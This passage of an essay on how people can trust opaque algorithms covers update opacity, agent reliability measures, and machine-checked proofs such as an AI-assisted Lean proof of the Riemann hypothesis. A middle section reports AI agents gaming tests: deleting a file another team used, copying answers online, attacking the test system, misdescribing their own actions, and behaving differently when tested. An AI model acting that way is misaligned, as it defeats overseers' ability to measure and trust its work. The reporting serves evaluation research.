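The last woman joined the MASAI trial in December 2022, and the final results appeared more than three years later because the researchers had to wait to see who developed cancer. A company can release several versions of a program in that time.

Evidence about an old version of a program does not carry over to a new one just because the new one is meant to be better. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and that the only way to become confident it hasn't seems to be running the software for a long time again.

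Joshua Hatherley's *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes a related problem, update opacity, in which experts cannot say why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. Hatherley thinks it is worst for users who already know and trust the old version.

Suppose an old version of an algorithm misjudges 50 of 1,000 patients, a new version misjudges 40, and they misjudge only 10 of the same patients. The new version is more accurate, but it misjudges 30 patients the old one got right. A doctor who has learned where the old version tends to fail will now check the wrong patients, and her results may get worse.

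*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes a hypothetical program that advises doctors on whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist centre. After eight months, new software on the hospitals' scanners changes the images slightly, and the company retrains the program. Its overall accuracy improves a little, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Four days later, a doctor who has not heard about the change follows the program's advice on a patient, who then gets worse. The company can show that the program stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed.

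Telling doctors about every update would overwhelm them. Ferrario and Hatherley propose that the company measure several properties of the system at each update, such as its accuracy, its robustness and its results for different groups. If *m*(*t*₀) is the list of measurements at the start and *m*(*t*) the list after an update, the company must tell users whenever

distance between *m*(*t*₀) and *m*(*t*) > ε,

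where ε is a threshold set for that use. In the stroke example, doctors might see a short notice that recommendations for patients over 75 may have changed.

The proposal depends heavily on what the company measures. If the list contains only overall accuracy, the stroke program's update would go unnoticed, because overall accuracy hardly moved. The company could also run both versions on the same old cases and report how many answers changed. It would have to keep the old version to do this, but wouldn't need to understand how either version works.

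### Agents that fail unpredictably

Testing is harder for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and may act differently each time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that an average success rate leaves out much of what users need to know. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, by running each one five times on every task in two sets. One set simulates airline customer service, and the other requires browsing the web and working with files.

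One of their 12 measures is consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)².

An agent's consistency on a task is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents that both succeed in 80% of attempts can therefore differ in consistency. If one always completes the same eight tasks out of ten, its consistency is 1, and users can learn which two tasks to do themselves. If the other has an 80% chance on every task, its consistency is 0.36, and it would complete the same task five times in a row just 33% of the time.

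Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months, models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Many still did worse when someone rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning. Newer models were better at estimating how often they succeed, but not consistently better at identifying which of their attempts had failed. Users need that second ability to decide which outputs to check.

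The study covers only two sets of tasks and one way of running the agents on each, so results could be better or worse for other uses. It also shows that errors in a test can distort its results. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the marking scheme, so Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out. The agents' scores improved considerably on the remaining 26.

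### Agents that game the test

Wrong answer keys affect every agent's score, but an agent can also raise its own score without doing the task, which is called reward hacking or specification gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found this in all the leading models it tested, and found that training models to reason increased it substantially. Gray Swan, a safety company quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, says models often pick up the habit in training, when they earn a reward for passing a check whether or not they did the work.

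In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how often agents cheat. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%, followed by three other OpenAI models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each had a rate of 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%.

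The differences between the best and worst models are far too large to be chance, but the low cheating rates are uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. By the rule of three, a model that never cheated in 125 runs could still have a true rate as high as 2.4%. If the five repeats of each scenario were so alike that they counted as one case, that upper bound would be about 11%. Gray Swan says the rate should be very close to zero because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day, but a test of this size can't confirm a rate that low.

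A model's measured rate of cheating depends on the test. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a set of tasks from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That figure describes the model's behaviour in one collection of situations, so it is not the model's true rate of cheating.

Cheating can make a model seem more capable than it is. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five models on hacking tasks that required finding a hidden piece of text. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five tried to break the rules, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. Some searched for the solution online or attacked the system running the test. A scorer that checks only whether the model found the text would count a copied answer as a success. Asking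 the models about it was not reliable either, since they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so even a properly measured score may not predict what they do in use.

### Which failures need a look inside

| Failure | Would more testing find it? | What information would help |
|---|---|---|
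| Rare errors | Yes, until the number of cases becomes impractical | How engineers designed and checked the system |
| Errors in a small group | Yes, if testers recruit enough of that group | Who was in the original test |
| Poor results at a new hospital | Yes, if someone tests there | Which features the system uses |
| A correct prediction that leads to harm, as with asthma | Not from old records | What the model has learned, read by someone who knows the field |
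| Changes after an update | Yes, if testers repeat the test | Which version is running and which answers have changed |
| Gaming the test | Not if the scorer checks only the result | A record of what the agent did |

More testing helps when failures show up as wrong answers on cases that somebody can collect and mark, but not when the marking itself is misleading. The asthma prediction matched the records, and an agent that copies the answer produces the right text, so both would be marked correct. Testing ten times as many cases would only have made the misleading score more precise.

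Most of the information in the last column can be obtained without understanding how a system computes its outputs. A hospital can find out who took part in a test or which version of the system it is running. An investigator can read an agent's list of actions and see that it opened the answer file, even if nobody knows why it did. This supports the reliabilists' claim that people can judge an opaque system from the outside, though judging it this way requires makers to disclose much more than a success rate.

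The asthma error is different because finding it required seeing what the model had learned. The researchers in the 1990s could inspect the rules but not the network, and they gave up a lot of accuracy as a result. Caruana's later model shows that they might not have had to, at least for records with meaningful columns such as age and asthma. A readable model is much harder to build for mammograms, so a hospital may have to accept that an error of this kind could remain, and keep checking its patients' outcomes after it starts using the program.

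## Can people check the answer instead of the algorithm?

A doctor can't check a mammogram program's risk score when she receives it, so her trust has to depend on what people know about the program. Anyone can check some other answers without knowing who or what found them.

Some answers can be checked without knowing how they were found. Someone who looks for the factors of 8,051 by dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes will succeed at the 23rd attempt, with 83. But if a stranger says that 8,051 is 83 × 97, one multiplication is enough to check it, even if the stranger used a secret program, guessed, or was wrong about the last hundred numbers. With larger numbers, finding the factors becomes far harder than checking them. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. The search reportedly took him three years of Sundays,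 but a patient person can redo the multiplication on paper in under an hour.

Other true answers have no short check. Suppose we want to colour whole numbers red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. Anyone can confirm the first claim by checking a successful colouring. The second claim is about every possible colouring, so no single example can confirm it. The computer proof takes up 200 terabytes, according to Newpost's *Η μεγαλύτερη απόδειξη στην ιστορία των μαθηματικών*, and even the compressed version is too long for anyone to read.

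AI has recently produced both easy-to-check and hard-to-check answers. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a formula found with the company's AI that disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim that functions of a certain type can always be reversed. Other mathematicians checked the arithmetic within days (*Levent Alpöge ne yaptı?*, 2026), but Alpöge's next famous result was much harder to check.

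### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It is a claim about the zeta function,

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers *s* where the sum itself has no value. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. According to the hypothesis, all those other points have real part ½. Computers could test one point after another forever without establishing this, so it needed a general proof.

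On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He published it not as an article but as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check each step. Reading one line per second without a break would take about 200 days. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the statement and the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

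Outside mathematicians checked the proof themselves. Andrew Sutherland at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled all 175,187 files and ran separate checking programs on them. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one program, nanoda, accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another, con-leche, in just over three. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

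### How a proof checker works

As a toy example, suppose the checker applies one rule, which lets a proof conclude *Q* from *P* and "if *P* then *Q*". Someone submits a five-line proof.

1. *A* (assumed)
2. If *A* then *B* (assumed)
3. If *B* then *C* (assumed)
4. *B* (from 1 and 2)
5. *C* (from 4 and 3)

For line 4, the checker finds lines 1 and 2 and confirms that they have the right form and that the rule gives *B*. It does the same for line 5. If line 5 had been *D*, the checker would have rejected the proof. The check does not depend on what the letters mean or why anyone chose these steps.

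Lean's logic is much richer, but a small part of the program, called the kernel, does the same job. Mathematicians and AI systems can use any method they like to find the steps, and the kernel tests each one. Claude often makes mistakes, as all language models do, but the kernel would have rejected a proof with a mistaken step, so nobody had to inspect Claude or check its track record.

An untrusted prover could still try to interfere with the checking. Lean files can run programs, and AI agents have been caught gaming tests. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore also checked an inert export, a copy of the proof's steps with no executable code.

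### What people still have to trust

The checker could be faulty. Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes, but programmers have written its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. Those proofs still need assumptions from outside the checker's logical system, because a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, as the logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931.

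Hardware can also fail, but to go unnoticed, a random fault would have to turn a rejection into an acceptance on every machine that runs the check. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that dozens of people recompiled the files without finding an error.

Every proof also starts from axioms, statements accepted without proof. Mathlib uses three standard ones, including one that lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns that a file can add other axioms, or use the word "sorry" to leave an unproved step that everything afterwards depends on. An author who added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could "prove" it in one line. Sutherland confirmed that the proof used only the three standard axioms.

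The remaining risk is that the computer has proved the wrong statement. The sum in the definition of zeta has a value only when the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and zeta is never zero there. If someone had defined the function only in that region, the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would be trivially true, because there would be no zeros to consider. Every kernel would accept the proof, even though mathematicians would have learned nothing from it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* therefore overstates the case in saying that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once.

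People have to compare the formal statement with what mathematicians mean, but the statement is short, so they can do that without reading 17 million lines. Other people wrote it before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have chosen a convenient version. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added it to Mathlib. Sutherland also tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Those derivations would probably fail if a definition were wrong.

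These precautions are necessary because a file can compile without proving the theorem in its title. In April 2025, Logan (2025) told other Lean users about a formalisation of the Riemann hypothesis that compiled without any "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, but did not claim the result was final and invited them to look for flaws. Mathematicians continued to treat the hypothesis as unproved until Alpöge released his files.

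### Can a proof be too long to read?

Philosophers had this argument about an earlier computer proof, that of the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to well over a thousand cases, which a computer then checked. No person could go through all the computer's work by hand.

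In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematical knowledge is. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end and see that the conclusion follows. Nobody had done that with this proof. People believed the theorem partly because they believed, from experience, that the computer had worked properly. Tymoczko accepted that the theorem was known, but concluded that some mathematical knowledge now depended on something like an experiment.

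He compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian mathematician so brilliant that his colleagues come to accept "Simon says" as grounds for believing results they can't check. If that isn't a proof, he asked, why is an appeal to a computer any better?

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that mathematicians had always relied on beliefs of this sort. Anyone who uses a long hand calculation also has to believe that whoever did it made no slips. Modern proofs strengthen their argument. According to VICE's *Um teórico de números teme que toda a matemática já publicada esteja errada*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard believes that nobody, living or dead, knows every detail of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, yet mathematicians accept it. They rely on senior colleagues who vouch for the parts they know, as in Hardwig's chain of experts.

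Tymoczko was right that experience plays a part in our confidence, but the comparison with Simon fits an AI's bare assertion much better than a proof in Lean. The Martians rely on the prover, whereas someone who accepts the Riemann proof relies on checkers that people can read, that accept or reject proofs from any source, and that other programmers have rewritten independently. In 2005, Georges Gonthier gave the four-colour theorem similar support by checking the whole proof with Coq, a general-purpose proof checker. Checking answers therefore still requires a reliable or transparent program, but it is a small one that specialists understand rather than a huge one that nobody does.

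Computers can also sometimes check an answer better than people can. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, asked for a computer check of one of his proofs because nobody else knew the area well enough to be sure it was correct. After six months of work, the proof turned out to be correct, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*.

### Certainty without understanding

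Scholze was also one of 25 Fields medallists who signed a declaration in September 2026 against AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. Tao (2026) published the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, because a person needed that insight to find it. They fear that with a rapid supply of true-or-false verdicts, problems will be solved without new insight.

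Scholze's two positions are consistent, because a person can be certain that a theorem is true without understanding why. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* quotes Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, on the Riemann proof: "Does that mean I understand it? Not yet". He added that he still had to do the work.

Even Alpöge was not yet an expert in the parts that Claude had worked out. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he warned his own account of them might make no sense. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes Brian Conrad of Stanford University calling it "completely outrageous" to release a proof one doesn't fully understand. His objection is about how mathematicians should behave and gives no reason to doubt the theorem.

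For some purposes, it is enough to know that a theorem is true. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime and showed that it never errs if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge's files prove the version of the hypothesis that the test needs. A programmer can now rely on the test without understanding either proof. But a mathematician who wants ideas for solving another problem can't get them from a certificate.

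The Jacobian counterexample is an extreme case of a result that people can verify at every step and still learn little from. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg said that it "tells us essentially nothing", according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*. The Riemann proof may be more instructive. When mathematicians analyzed an earlier AI proof of a weaker result, they found many familiar ideas that nobody had managed to combine, according to Jonathan Keating in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*.

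Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will seem weaker over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he argues that what counts as understanding has changed before, and that a community can come to understand an AI's proof together. A checker can help, because people can cut or rearrange a proof and find out at once whether it still works. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team has already reduced the Riemann proof to some 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. But people have to want to do this work, and the medallists worry that a field flooded with solutions will have too few who do.

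### Answers that have no checker

Most answers that doctors, judges and officials get from algorithms cannot be proved like theorems. No chain of logical steps leads from the pixels of a mammogram to a diagnosis of cancer. If a program marks a suspicious spot, a biopsy can confirm that it is cancer. If the program finds nothing, the result is harder to confirm, because nobody can biopsy every piece of healthy-looking tissue.

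People can check a forecast only after the event, which is too late for a decision that depends on it. If the forecast is a probability, a single outcome hardly tests it. Parole decisions are even harder to check. If a board keeps a prisoner in jail because of a high risk score, nobody will find out whether he would have reoffended, and no outcome could show how much risk a society ought to accept. For such systems, people have to fall back on statistical testing and whatever they can learn about how the system works. A good explanation can make some errors easier to spot, but it doesn't let people check a diagnosis the way they can check a proof.

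Software is harder to check than a mathematical proof but easier to check than a medical diagnosis. Suppose a program must add two whole numbers from 0 to 255 and cap the total at 255, so that 123 + 200 gives 255. A faulty version starts again from zero after 255 and returns 67. The two versions give the same result for every pair whose total is at most 255, which is about half of the 65,536 possible pairs. A programmer who tries only small numbers could run thousands of tests without seeing the fault. Some developers rely on quick trials to check code written by an AI agent, and those trials can miss this kind of fault.

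With so few pairs, a computer could try them all. For larger numbers it can't, but formal verification can prove that a program gives the right result for every input. Taubert (2017), in *Equivalence proofs with SAW*, uses it to compare two versions of the addition program. He notes that such a proof is only as good as the specification, which describes what the program should do. If the specification left out the limit of 255, a checker could certify the faulty version as correct.

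For many programs, writing the specification is the hard part. Researchers in France have used formal verification to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits, according to Aditya Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. That works because benefit rules are written down. But in the Dutch childcare scandal, officials' harsh reading of the written rules caused much of the harm, and a program that applied that reading correctly would have passed the check.
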